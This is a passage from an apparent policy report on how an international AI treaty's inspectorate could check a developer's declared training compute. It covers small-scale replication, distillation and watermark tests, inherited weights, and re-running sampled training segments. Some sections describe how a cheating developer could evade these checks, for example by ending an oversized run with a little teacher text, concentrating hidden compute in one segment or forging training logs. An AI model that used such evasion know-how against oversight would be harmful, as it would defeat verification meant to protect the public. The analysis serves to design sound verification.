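A developer with a new architecture could have the opposite problem. Gundlach and colleagues note that some methods might do worse than the standard at small scale and better at large scale, so an honest developer could fail a small-scale comparison. The developer should be able to ask for one more pair of runs at 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the declared run, which would take about two days for each method on the same chips. But a developer that has built an ordinary transformer and claims a gain that appears only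 at full size should not expect to be believed.

Measurement error also grows as the trend is extrapolated further. If each of the four gaps has a standard error of 10% and the trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, the extrapolated gain is known to within a factor of about 1.4. If the estimate is 4.2, the true gain could be anywhere from about 2.9 to 6.

Even a perfect result shows only that the method could have produced the model with the declared compute. To find out how the developer actually trained the model, the inspectorate has to re-run parts of the original training.

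### DeepSeek's low figure

The best-known dispute over a surprisingly low compute figure concerns the Chinese company DeepSeek. In December 2024, its technical report on the model DeepSeek-V3 gave 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion training tokens and about 2.8 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time, which the company valued at $5.6 million. A month later, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. Many commentators then took $5.6 million to be the cost of R1, or of all the work DeepSeek had done to develop it.

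DeepSeek had not claimed that. Its report said the sum covered only the official training of V3 and excluded earlier research and experiments. The sum was also a notional rental price, so it didn't show what the company had spent on chips and staff. Nor did it include R1's further training, whose cost DeepSeek disclosed only in September 2025, at about $294,000.

An AI agreement would have to specify whether such experiments count toward its compute limit. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It caps each training run separately, so a developer wouldn't have to add all its experiments together. But its definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches", which are systematic trials of different settings. A developer that found its efficient method through hundreds of trial runs might have to count those trials as a single training run.

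Outsiders could check DeepSeek's figures against each other. The rule of thumb gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3, about a third of what the chips could have done in 2.8 million GPU-hours at their 16-bit peak. That is an ordinary level of use, so the figures are consistent. Outsiders could also confirm the number of parameters from the released weights. Within days of R1's release, researchers at Berkeley reproduced the basic idea behind its training in a model with 3 billion parameters. That was good evidence that the technique worked, but it didn't show how much compute DeepSeek had used.

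Later outside estimates, including the one for R1 by Scher and colleagues, are close to DeepSeek's own figure. The MIRI post cites 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for a successor, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The agreement between the outside estimates and DeepSeek's figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimates rely on DeepSeek's own count of training tokens. No outside group is publicly known to have retrained V3 or audited the original logs. Epoch AI says that if methods improve several times a year, it is unsurprising that DeepSeek caught up with o1 so quickly, "especially if there was a lot of distillation involved".

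The low figure is plausible and widely accepted, but nobody outside the company has verified it. DeepSeek published far more about its method than most developers do. Under a treaty, submitting the same material would be a good start for a responding state, but the inspectorate would still need the small-scale check and the training records.

### What the answer costs the developer

To prove its efficiency gain, a developer has to reveal how it achieved it, which may be its most valuable secret. The data is the hardest part to protect because the largest test model needs about 470 billion tokens, or 12% of the training set, and the team has to be able to read them.

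The work could take place on computers that the inspectorate keeps disconnected from the internet, with the developer's engineers present. Only the scores, the compute used and a short statement about the data would leave the building. Team members could agree not to work for a competitor for a few years. The developer could also start with the parts of its method that others have already published. If these account for a factor of 3, it may be able to attribute the remaining factor of 1.4 to measurement error and keep the rest of its method secret.

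The second drawback is legal, because a developer who gives this answer may be admitting to research that Article VIII of the draft treaty restricts. The article covers improvements to the methods used to create frontier models, if they would raise "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". Article II defines methods to include architectures, optimisers, tokenizer methods and data curation.

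Scher and colleagues explain that their similar agreement restricts research as well as compute because developers could otherwise keep making more capable models under the cap by improving their algorithms. The research restriction is meant to prevent improvements such as an efficiency gain of 4.2.

The developer still has some defences. The inspectorate's research division must classify restricted research as Controlled, which developers may do under monitoring, or Banned. The draft doesn't define a frontier model, so the developer could argue that its 30-billion-parameter model isn't one. Article VIII also restricts research, not the use of existing knowledge, so a developer that found its method before the treaty took effect, or took it from published work, may not have broken any rule. Old commitments or dated publications would help prove this.

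The check itself could violate the same article, which forbids states from sharing or assisting Banned research. A developer that hands a banned method to a neutral team might be doing that. The treaty should exempt work done for the inspectorate during a clarification.

The treaty could also settle the status of a method before anyone makes an accusation. The inspectorate already receives the training code before a declared run, and its research division could classify any new methods in the code then. If the division approved a method, or did not object by the deadline, the developer should be able to cite it in its defence. A developer that left the method out of the submitted code should not get this protection.

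Some discoveries happen by accident, for example when an engineer fixes a fault in the data and finds that the model learns twice as fast. Article IX requires each state to set up a secure channel for reporting inadvertent discoveries of restricted methods. The treaty could add that a prompt report protects the developer from punishment, while a report made after an accusation only reduces the penalty.

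If the efficiency answer succeeds, it also creates a problem for the inspectorate, because anyone with the same method could now match the performance of a 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP model without exceeding the cap of 10^24 FLOP. To restore the old limit on performance, the cap would have to fall to about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of what the developer declared for the accused model. Article III lets the Director-General change the cap immediately for thirty days if waiting would be a security risk, after which the Council has to approve the change.

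## Answering that the capability came from another model

A developer that can't point to a faulty measurement or a better method may still be innocent, because somebody else may have used the missing compute. Its model may have learned from a stronger model's text (distillation) or started from an earlier model's parameters (inherited weights). Developers often do both, so the answer is easy to believe. Whether it clears the accused depends on whether the agreement counts the other model's compute and how much of the 4.2-fold excess that model explains.

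### Why a student outperforms its own compute

Most text on the web gives conclusions without showing how anyone reached them. A strong teacher model can write out every step for any question the developer chooses, so the student model learns more from each token. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, trained small student models on about 1,000 teacher answers each. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, solved 39.8% of 500 mathematics problems before this training and 53.4% afterwards, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the teacher. The training used each answer three times, up to 2,048 tokens per answer, so it took at most about 1.1 × 10^17 FLOP. On a reference curve with a slope of −0.1, the fall in error from 60.2% to 46.6% would look like the result of 13 times as much training compute.

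Some of that gain comes from the student picking up the teacher's habit of reasoning at length, which raises scores even without new knowledge. Practice at answering questions explains little of the gain. The student reached only 42.6% when it was trained on answers to the same questions from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out long reasoning.

Inherited weights save compute differently, by letting the developer skip the early part of the new model's training. Upstage built Solar Open 2 partly from Solar Open 100B, the model it had defended against an accusation of copying GLM. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), Upstage carried over 5.69 billion parameters, 2.3% of the new model's 250 billion. These were the parts whose shape hadn't changed, such as the token tables, much of the attention layers and the one expert that processes every token. Nearly everything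 else, including 320 new experts, started from random values.

Upstage measured the benefit on a trial model with 200 billion parameters. The model needed 12.6 billion tokens to reach a given training error with the old weights and 21.5 billion without them, about 1.7 times as many. If the old weights gave a fixed head start, they saved about 9 billion tokens out of the roughly 12 trillion in the full pretraining run, or less than a thousandth. If the factor of 1.7 held to the end, they saved the equivalent of more than 8 trillion tokens. The factor was still growing over the range Upstage reports, from 1.15 to 1.7, but that range covers only the first fifth of a percent of the full run. A responding state that quoted the 1.7 as its explanation would therefore claim far more than Upstage showed.

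### Whose compute counts

Suppose the developer in the invented case says that a teacher with 300 billion active parameters wrote 0.5 trillion of the 4 trillion training tokens. Writing text needs only the forward pass, so it costs about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token:

$$2 \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \times (5 \times 10^{11}) = 3 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Adding this to the declared 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP gives 1.02 × 10^24 FLOP, just over the cap. Under one reasonable way of counting, the developer has therefore admitted a violation by offering an innocent explanation.

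The compute total depends on what an agreement counts. Developers rarely keep everything a teacher model generates. In *Watermark Basins*, a study of how to detect distillation, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) generated 5,000 answers and trained on the best 1,900. At that rate, the developer's teacher would have generated about 1.3 trillion tokens to supply 0.5 trillion. An agreement could also count the teacher's own training, which would have taken 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP if the teacher was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

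| What the agreement counts | Total in FLOP | Under the cap of 10^24? |
|---|---|---|
| The student's training only | 7.2 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Also the teacher text that the student read | 1.02 × 10^24 | No, by 2% |
| Also the teacher text that the developer discarded | 1.5 × 10^24 | No |
| Also the teacher's own training | About 2.8 × 10^25 | No |

The 2% excess doesn't justify punishing a state, because it is smaller than the error in the rule of thumb. The developer would have been just under the cap with 0.46 trillion tokens of teacher text instead of 0.5 trillion.

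The European Union counts the compute that a teacher model uses to write a student's training data. Recital 111 of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation, along with pretraining and fine-tuning, among the activities that count toward a model's training compute, and the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 follow it. New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of the largest models, took another approach. In the version that the legislature passed in June 2025, before later amendments, a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if its own compute had cost more than $5 million, however little text the teacher had written. The invented student would fall below that threshold, because its declared run would take about 500,000 hours on H100 chips, or roughly $1 million at $2 an hour.

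The European approach is better for a compute cap because it produces a number that the inspectorate can compare with the limit. That number should include the compute used to generate discarded text. Otherwise, a developer could use any amount of uncounted compute by having a teacher model write a hundred answers and keeping only one. Counting the teacher's training as well would make almost every student of a large model illegal, and would count the same compute again for each new student.

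But the teacher's training matters under the agreement too. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a developer could train a model with 300 billion active parameters on only about 0.56 trillion tokens, fewer than two per parameter, which is far too few for a good teacher. The teacher must therefore be older than the agreement, come from a country outside it, or have been trained in violation of it. This is partly why the requesting state asks for the names of earlier models in its third and fourth questions. If the teacher is a closed commercial model, its owner may be the only one who knows how many active parameters it has, and without that number nobody can work out how much compute it took to generate its text.

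Other models can write a large share of a model's training text. Upstage says it used a 4-to-6 ratio of real to synthetic text for Solar Open 2, which implies about 6 trillion synthetic tokens in the main pretraining stage. A teacher with 300 billion active parameters would have needed 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to write them, more than three times Solar Open 2's own training compute as estimated by the rule of thumb.

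Inherited weights are harder to count, because the new model may use only part of the old one. Training Solar Open 100B took about 1.44 × 10^24 FLOP. Upstage carried over 5.6% of its parameters to the successor, which would suggest attributing 8 × 10^22 FLOP of the old run to the new model. But nearly all the copied parameters are used on every token, and they number almost half of the old model's 12 billion active parameters. By that measure, the figure is nearly 7 × 10^23. A rule that counted the whole of the old run would be crude, but nobody could argue about the amount, and a developer that found it too harsh could start from random weights. The rule would need an exception for copying a few layers that make no measurable difference.

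### Checking a declared teacher

Researchers designed most tests for distillation to catch developers that deny it. In a clarification, the developer admits to distillation, so the inspectorate gets far more help than those researchers assumed. The inspectorate also has to watch for the opposite lie, in which a developer that trained its model too long claims the capability came from a teacher model it barely used.

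Rawat and colleagues compare the student with the model it was before the teacher's lessons. They give several candidate teachers the same questions, then measure how surprising each teacher's answers are to the student and to its base model. The measure, ℓ, is the average negative log-probability per token, and the score for each teacher is

$$\text{score} = \ell_{\text{base}} - \ell_{\text{student}}$$

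A high score means that the student predicts this teacher's writing much better than its base model did. The comparison with the base model is essential because some teachers' writing is easy for any model to predict. When Rawat and colleagues judged only by how well the student predicted each teacher's writing, they never identified the right teacher for students of gpt-oss-120b or Qwen3-8B.

With the base model, the test identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 students that the researchers had trained themselves, and from ten candidates for seven publicly released models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1. Changing the subject of the questions from mathematics to programming had little effect on the test's accuracy. But when distillation used an unusual prompt format, the test identified the teacher of only two students out of four, or three when the researchers showed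 the candidate teachers examples of the student's style.

Naming the best candidate is easier than deciding whether there was any teacher at all. For that, Rawat and colleagues require the top candidate to beat the runner-up by a set margin on two separate collections of questions. When they set the margin using other students of the same teachers, the test confirmed 13 of the 19 true teachers. It made no false accusations in the 19 trials from which they had removed the true teacher, though so few trials are compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 15%. When the teacher was new to the test, it made five false accusations out of 19. All six of the students that the test missed had learned from Llama 3.3 70B, whose plainer answers left a fainter trace. (One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the work and has accused a competitor of distillation.)

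The test depends on what the student's developer and the teacher's owner can supply. When the researchers used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, without its reasoning, the test identified none of its seven students. Owners of many commercial models hide the models' reasoning, so they would have to provide it. The test also needs a suitable base model. One student of gpt-oss-120b had started from a version of Llama that could already follow instructions, and the test failed when the researchers compared the student with a version that couldn't. An honest developer can supply the exact checkpoint from which training on the teacher's text began. No such checkpoint exists if the developer mixed that text into pretraining from the start, as the developer in the invented case may have done. Rawat and colleagues tested only students that had learned from their teacher in a final stage of training.

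### Marks in the teacher's text

A watermark gives stronger evidence if the teacher's owner added it to the teacher's output before the student was trained. A language model picks each token partly at random. A watermark replaces some of that randomness with a pattern based on a secret key and the preceding tokens. Readers don't notice the pattern, but a student that trains on enough marked text learns a faint version of it.

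Chang and colleagues at Meta look for that pattern in the student's answers. They feed the answers to a small separate model and calculate how training on them would change its weights. They do the same with text the teacher wrote using its real key and each of 999 decoy keys. After removing the changes that any training on the same subject would cause, they rank the keys by how closely each one's effect matches that of the student's answers. If the student never saw marked text, the real key has a one in a thousand chance of coming first.

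In tests on 1,200 student models of 24 designs, the new method ranked the real key first for 79% of students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. At the same false-alarm rate, an older method that counts favoured tokens detected 29% and 1.3% respectively. The new method did no better than chance when a tenth or less of the student's training examples carried the watermark. It also missed almost every student when the questions came from a different field. For example, programming questions identified only 5% of students trained on mathematics, even at a looser false-alarm rate of 1%. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a student was not trained on watermarked text.

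Further training on clean text also hides the watermark from anyone who sees only the student's answers. After a round of training on general reasoning, the method detected the one-token watermark in 1% of students at the looser rate. A different test, which needs the student's weights and the original teacher text, still detected it in 82%. Chang and colleagues treat that test as unrealistic because a thief wouldn't hand over the stolen text, but a developer trying to prove it had a teacher would hand over the text.

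To make the mark easier to learn, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, use a small stand-in for the student to choose marked tokens that a student is likely to absorb. With teacher answers of the same quality on school mathematics, the chance of seeing so strong a signal in an innocent model fell from 9% to 1%, which is still too high to support a charge between governments.

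All such marks have to be in place beforehand. According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic has marked the text of Claude models released since August 2026, so the method can't help with text from older Claude models. The model's owner also has to use its secret key to help a company that may have copied from it.

Tests that need neither a watermark nor a base model exist, but they are less mature. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Leave It to the Experts*, compare how mixture-of-experts models send different subjects to different experts, and train small substitutes for models whose insides they can't see. In nine pairs of student models, each with one distilled from DeepSeek-R1, their method identified the distilled one every time when it used substitutes for both student and teacher. Nine correct choices are compatible with a true accuracy of 72%. Because every pair contained a distilled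 model, the trial did not measure how often the method would flag a model that was not distilled. Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, present a method that needs only the student's weights and the ability to query the teacher, but they tested it on image models, not language models.

| Test | What it needs | Distilled students found | False alarms |
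|---|---|---|---|
| Rawat and colleagues, familiar teacher | Base model, teacher's reasoning | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Rawat and colleagues, new teacher | Base model, teacher's reasoning | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| Chang and colleagues, one-token watermark | Secret key, watermark placed in advance | 79% | 0.1% |
| Chang and colleagues, three-token watermark | Secret key, watermark placed in advance | 45% | 0.1% |
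| Li and colleagues | Answers from student and teacher | 9 of 9 pairs | Not measured |

A developer that cheated could pass most of these tests. Rawat and colleagues checked one of their student models every 16 examples and could identify its teacher after 32. Chang and colleagues' student models learned the watermark from 1,900 answers. A developer that planned to exceed the cap could therefore finish its long training run with a few thousand answers from a well-known teacher, then cite the positive test as evidence that its model's capability came from that teacher.

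Generation logs are the best protection against an exaggerated claim, because they show how much the teacher wrote. The teacher's operator normally records each request and answer, at least for a time. The inspectorate could draw 1,000 passages at random from the 0.5 trillion tokens that the developer attributes to the teacher, and ask the operator to find them in its logs. If the operator found them all, the inspectorate could be 95% confident that at least 99.7% of the text came from the teacher. The developer may have edited the text or had another model rewrite it, so the inspectorate should also ask for the unedited version. If the developer ran the teacher itself, the logs are its own and need the same scrutiny as its training records.

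### Tracing inherited weights

A claim of inherited weights is harder to fake. Models trained from different random starting values end up with unrelated weights, so a developer that trained its model from a random start can't later make its weights resemble those of another developer's model. The inspectorate can check the correlation between the accused model and the declared base layer by layer, the kind of test that exposed Naver's reuse of an Alibaba encoder and cleared Solar Open 100B.

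The developer should say which parts it copied. Almost all of Solar Open 2's weights belong to experts that Upstage started from random values, so a comparison averaged over all the weights would mostly measure those experts rather than the copied parts. The copied parts also changed during training on about 12 trillion tokens, so the inspectorate should also ask for the earliest checkpoint, in which they would still be nearly identical to the old model's.

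Tests that use only a model's answers are a poor substitute. *TokenPrint* compares each model's 20 most likely next tokens after 250 fixed prompts. For five models that DeepSeek had built on other companies' weights, the true base was always among the two closest matches but came first only once. When the researchers removed the true base from the collection, the closest match was always another model from the same company, so a developer could name the wrong base and still look truthful. The method also does not reliably distinguish shared weights from shared training data. Models that were trained on identical data but shared no weights scored 0.48 on average, higher than the 0.39 for models that shared a base.

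Proof that a developer started from another model doesn't show how much further it trained that model. The developer could be telling the truth about the base model and still have trained it on five times as many tokens as it declared.

### How much of the gap the teacher explains

A positive distillation test has the same weakness, because it shows that the student model learned from the teacher but not that it learned anything useful. Rawat and colleagues trained 24 students in their main experiment and excluded five because they hadn't improved on both of the researchers' mathematics tests. In Chang and colleagues' study, some of the smallest students still solved fewer than 2% of the problems in a school mathematics test after distillation.

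If the teacher's text came in a separate final stage, the inspectorate can quickly measure its effect by applying the accuser's own estimator to the last checkpoint from before that stage. In the invented case, an estimate close to 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP would mean that the teacher accounts for nearly all of the excess, while one still close to 3 × 10^24 would mean that it accounts for almost none. Because that checkpoint hasn't yet learned to follow instructions, testing how well it predicts ordinary text would work better than asking it questions.

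If the developer mixed the teacher's text into the whole of pretraining, the inspectorate has to retrain small students with and without it. A neutral team could use the four sizes proposed for checking a more efficient method, from 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, and train three models of each size. All three would share the developer's code and seven-eighths of its data. The remaining eighth would be:

- the teacher's text, for the first model
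- answers to the same questions by a model no stronger than the accuser's reference models, for the second
- more of the developer's ordinary text, for the third

The gap between the first two models measures the teacher's skill. The gap between the second and third measures how well the developer chose its questions, which belongs under training efficiency. Without the second model, a developer with an ordinary teacher and very good questions could credit the whole gain to distillation. All 12 models together would take about 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 30 hours on a thousand H100s at 40% of their peak speed.

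Suppose the third model needs twice as much compute as the first to reach the same score, and the trend suggests that this ratio would hold at full size. The teacher's text then explains a factor of 2, and the developer still has to account for the remaining factor of 2.1. A better training method may explain it, but only if the developer measured that method on data without the teacher's text. Otherwise the developer would be counting the same gain twice.

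Small students may learn less from a strong teacher than large students do, because they can't follow its reasoning. This would make the check unfair to an honest developer. The team could guard against this by training the small students on only the easier part of the teacher's text, or by adding a larger pair of students if the gain clearly grows with student size.

### When the teacher belongs to somebody else

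A developer that names a competitor's model as its teacher may be admitting to unauthorised copying. The big American AI companies forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers. In February 2026 OpenAI told American lawmakers that China's DeepSeek had trained its models by distilling American ones. The same month, Google said that attackers had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts in an attempt to clone it, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had already said in January 2025 that there was substantial evidence of DeepSeek distilling OpenAI's models.

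The companies were in a good position to know because they can see who sends requests, from which addresses and in what patterns. They detect distillation mainly from these records, as Rawat and colleagues describe. But outsiders can't examine the records, and the accusers compete with the accused. The records also show only what somebody collected, not what a model was trained on.

DeepSeek published its fullest answer before these complaints, in the version of its R1 paper that appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. The company said it hadn't deliberately trained on text from OpenAI's models, but that the web pages in its data contained many answers those models had written. This is plausible, since such answers are common on the web, but very hard to disprove. A responding state could make the same claim about almost any recent model. The claim explains nothing without an estimate of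 how much of the training data consisted of such answers, so the state should have to provide one.

Independent tests haven't settled the matter. Rawat and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 and ranked OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview near the top of the list of possible teachers. They also found that R1, like o1, tends to use unusual typographic characters. They call these findings preliminary, and their result for OpenAI's own gpt-oss-120b shows why. The test ranked DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview as its most likely teachers, which, taken at face value, would mean that OpenAI copied from DeepSeek, the company it accuses of copying. Rawat and colleagues had no suitable base model for gpt-oss, so they used GPT-2 XL, which is years older. They also suspect that the candidate teachers had themselves learned from o1.

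Even if Anthropic's count is right, it doesn't show that Claude accounts for much of any model's performance. At an assumed 3,000 tokens per exchange, 16 million exchanges would produce about 48 billion tokens across three companies, a tenth of the teacher's text in the invented case. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, or less than half a billion tokens. But a small amount of good reasoning can raise test scores a lot, as Qwen2.5-3B's 1,000 answers did, so the inspectorate would need the retraining check to find out how much Claude contributed.

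Accusing a developer of copying also weakens the accusation that it used too much training compute. A government that says a foreign developer stole its capabilities from American models has already offered an explanation for a high compute estimate. The government can still make both accusations if there is too little stolen text to account for the excess, but it should have to show that. The owner of the copied model can prove the theft only by confirming from its logs that the developer's model had help, which would aid the developer it wants punished.

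The developer may prefer not to name the teacher model, because revealing a breach of contract with a foreign company may lead to lawsuits and sanctions. But if it stays silent, the compute finding remains unexplained. Limits on what the requesting state may do with an answer would make honesty more attractive, but a government's promise cannot bind the teacher's owner. The developer could name the teacher to the inspectorate alone, and the inspectorate would then ask the owner to search its logs for sample passages. The owner would learn that somebody had used its text, but not who, unless it could identify the developer from its own records.

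### Uranium on imported parts

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a similar claim. In 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found particles of highly enriched uranium at Natanz, where Iran was building centrifuges to enrich uranium. Iran said it had never enriched uranium, and in August it said the particles came from second-hand centrifuge parts bought through foreign middlemen.

The explanation contradicted Iran's earlier claim that the programme was entirely its own work. It also didn't fit all the evidence. In early 2004 the agency reported that the parts made in Iran carried mostly low-enriched uranium, while the imported ones carried both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium. If all the contamination had come from the imports, it should have been more alike on the two sets of parts.

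The best test was to examine similar parts that had never been in Iran. Pakistan, the source of the supply network, had such parts but did not want inspectors at its nuclear sites, so in May 2005 it sent some old centrifuge parts to the agency in Vienna, where inspectors took samples. That September the agency concluded that the results, on balance, supported Iran's account of where most of the highly enriched particles had come from. It couldn't reach a definite conclusion about all the contamination, particularly the low-enriched uranium.

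The check took two years and depended on a third country that had little to gain from it. An AI inspectorate would often need similar help from the owner of the teacher model, and a ten-day deadline can only oblige the responding state to name the teacher and hand over its own evidence. The agreement should therefore require every party to make its developers search their logs when the inspectorate asks. Otherwise, a developer whose model did get its capability from a teacher could never prove it if the teacher's owner refused to help.

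Iran's explanation was largely true, but it didn't clear the country. In October 2003, while inspectors were investigating the particles, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium gas at a workshop in Tehran without telling the agency. In September 2005, three weeks after the report that supported Iran's account of the imported parts, the agency's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because it had repeatedly failed to report nuclear work.

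## Checking training records without visiting the site

A developer that kept a full record of its training run may be able to answer a compute finding by having other people repeat parts of the run and check whether they get the recorded results. This is a more direct answer than criticising the measurement, proving a better method or naming a teacher model. The checks can be run on computers far from the developer's data centre.

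### What a full record contains

A full record holds everything that somebody would need to repeat the run:

- the training code and its settings, including the software versions and the type of chip
- the training data, in the exact order in which the model read it
- the random seeds, which are the numbers that determine the model's random starting values and every later random choice
- checkpoints saved at regular intervals
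- the logs, which show the model's error at each step, any interruptions and the chips in use

Keeping such a record takes little extra work. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) note in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that developers of large models already save checkpoints routinely. Beyond that, their method only requires developers to fix the data order and the starting seeds, and to store the seeds.

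The checkpoints must be complete enough for training to resume from them. AdamW, the usual optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight, so these must be saved too. At the usual precision, a resumable checkpoint of the 30-billion-parameter model in the invented case takes up about 360 gigabytes, compared with 60 gigabytes for the weights alone. A hundred resumable checkpoints take up about 36 terabytes.

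Logs are the weakest part of the record. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) trained small models and invented part of the training statistics for some of them. None of the three anomaly-detection programs they tried could tell invented statistics from real ones much better than chance, but re-running short stretches of the training caught most of the fakes.

### What a verified chain proves

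The checkpoints divide the run into segments. If the run in the invented case is divided into 100 segments, each covers 40 billion tokens and takes 7.2 × 10^21 FLOP. The first segment starts from random values, which anyone can regenerate from the seed, and the last ends at the released weights. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the checker has to confirm that each segment starts exactly where the previous one ended. Otherwise a developer could submit segments from one run and the finished model from another. The checker can rule this out by comparing the checkpoints' fingerprints.

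If every segment is genuine, the chain shows that 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP is enough to produce these exact weights. That is the strongest answer to a charge of overtraining, because it holds even if nobody can explain why the model performs so well. Small-scale replication can only show that a method might have produced the model with the declared compute.

The chain doesn't show what else the developer trained. The released model's record could be perfect even if a second model exceeded the cap. If that second model also served as a teacher, its text would be among the 4 trillion tokens, and re-running a segment would reproduce the text's effect without revealing its origin. The inspectorate therefore still has to search the data for text written by other models and apply the teacher tests. If training began from inherited weights, the chain goes back only as far as those weights, so the earlier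 model needs its own record.

### Re-running a sample

Repeating all 100 segments would mean training the whole model again. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a monitoring system in which developers keep training transcripts and inspectors check them by retraining. As Ansari describes the proposal, the checks would run on a neutral cluster that both sides trust and neither controls alone. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It also lists re-running declared work at the inspectorate's own facility as a possible check.

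In a clarification, partial re-running could work like this:

1. The developer freezes its record by lodging a commitment for each checkpoint, the data order and the seeds.
2. The two sides draw segments at random, using a method that neither can predict or control.
3. For each drawn segment, the developer loads the starting checkpoint, the data and the recorded end checkpoint onto the neutral cluster.
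4. The cluster repeats the training and compares its result with the recorded one.

Even an honest segment won't match exactly, because chips can add numbers in a different order each time and so round them differently. Nguyen and colleagues measure the mismatch relative to how far the weights moved:

$$\text{error} = \frac{\lVert w_{\text{repeated}} - w_{\text{recorded}} \rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{repeated}} - w_{\text{start}} \rVert}$$

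An error near 0 means the segment is genuine. If the developer never did the training and recorded the starting weights again as the result, the error is 1. For errors in between, whether the segment passes depends on the tolerance. One partly fabricated segment in the tests had an error of 0.58 and passed because the tolerance for that model was 0.65. The inspectorate could keep the tolerance low by using the same type of chip as the developer and running one segment twice to see how much genuine results differ.

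Suppose that 10 of the 100 segments are false. The chance that a random sample of k segments includes at least one of them is

$$P = 1 - \binom{90}{k} \Big/ \binom{100}{k}$$

The table gives the results for the invented case, with the chips running at 40% of their peak speed.

| Segments re-run | Chance of finding a false one if 10 are false | Chance if only 1 is false | FLOP | Days on 256 H100s | Days on 1,000 H100s |
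|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42% | 5% | 3.6 × 10^22 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 67% | 10% | 7.2 × 10^22 | 8 | 2 |
| 20 | 90% | 20% | 1.44 × 10^23 | 16 | 4 |
| 25 | 95% | 25% | 1.8 × 10^23 | 21 | 5 |

On 256 chips, a team could re-run five segments within the draft treaty's five-day deadline, but only if it started almost immediately, and it would be more likely to miss a false record than to find it. Twenty segments would take longer than even the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten days. They would use about 100,000 chip-hours, or $200,000 at $2 per chip-hour, so cost isn't the obstacle. A bigger cluster would help, because each segment has its own starting checkpoint and they can all run at once. It would also be sensible to apply the deadline only to handing over the record and allow separate time for re-running it.

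Shorter segments help even more, because the chance of finding a false one depends on how many segments the team draws and hardly at all on their length. With 1,000 checkpoints instead of 100, the team could re-run 20 segments in less than two days on 256 chips. If a tenth of all segments were false, it would still find at least one about 88% of the time. Rounding differences would also have less time to grow, but storage would rise to 360 terabytes.

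The assumption that a tenth of the record is false matters more than any of this. If the accuser's central estimate is right, the developer has to hide about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Re-running any segment would expose hidden training that was spread evenly, because every segment would be false. But if the developer put it all in one segment, a random sample of 20 would miss it four times out of five. That segment would contain more than 300 times its declared compute, and the model would probably change far more there than in the segments on either side. Choi and colleagues describe checks that plot how far the weights moved in each segment and look for sudden changes in the model's error on text it hasn't seen. These checks take little compute, so the inspectorate should run them on the whole record, then re-run the segments that look unusual as well as a random sample.

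The arithmetic has held up reasonably well in small experiments. When Nguyen and colleagues fabricated a tenth of a record and sampled ten segments, between 31% and 49% of the false records passed, depending on the type of model. Their formula predicted at most 35%. But the model in the invented case is 60,000 times as large as their largest models, which had about 500,000 parameters. No one is publicly known to have settled a dispute over a large model this way.

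### Records from before the dispute

Researchers have shown that records of this kind can be forged, so it matters when the developer committed to them. A developer that assembles its record after an accusation already has the finished weights and knows what the record has to prove, advantages it would not have had if it had lodged its commitments before training. Choi and colleagues therefore want the seeds and data order fixed in advance. Otherwise a developer could look for a second, more convenient training history that leads to the same weights.

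Article IV of the draft treaty would give the inspectorate much of the necessary evidence early, because states must report a run of this size, with its code, before it starts. The inspectorate then has 30 days to respond and can extend that period. If it doesn't respond in time, the run counts as approved. The inspectorate also approves a set of small changes that the developer may make during training, and the developer must report each change when making it.

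When the accusation came in the invented case, the inspectorate could therefore immediately check whether the code in the developer's record matched the code on file. Developers often change things during a run, as Marin did when it replaced its mathematics data, so a difference wouldn't prove cheating. But the developer should have reported the change at the time, and would need a good explanation if it hadn't.

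Article IV doesn't explicitly mention seeds or data order, and it requires checkpoints only on request. An agreement could close this gap by requiring developers to lodge a commitment for the seeds and data order before the run and for each checkpoint during it. Each commitment is typically a 32-byte fingerprint, so a thousand would fit in a short email. Nguyen and colleagues use a Merkle tree to combine many fingerprints into one. The developer can later reveal one checkpoint and prove that it belonged to the original set while keeping the others secret.

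The inspectorate could also use its right to request checkpoints on a few unannounced dates during the run. Any record the developer produced later would have to match those checkpoints, and the developer could not alter the inspectorate's copies after the accusation.

A commitment lodged after the accusation still has some value because it prevents further changes to the records. For a model trained before the agreement took effect, it may be the only commitment available. The inspectorate shouldn't presume the developer is dishonest because the commitment is late, but it should re-run more segments and look for dated evidence held by a third party, such as a cloud company's backups.

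### Cheaper tests of the data

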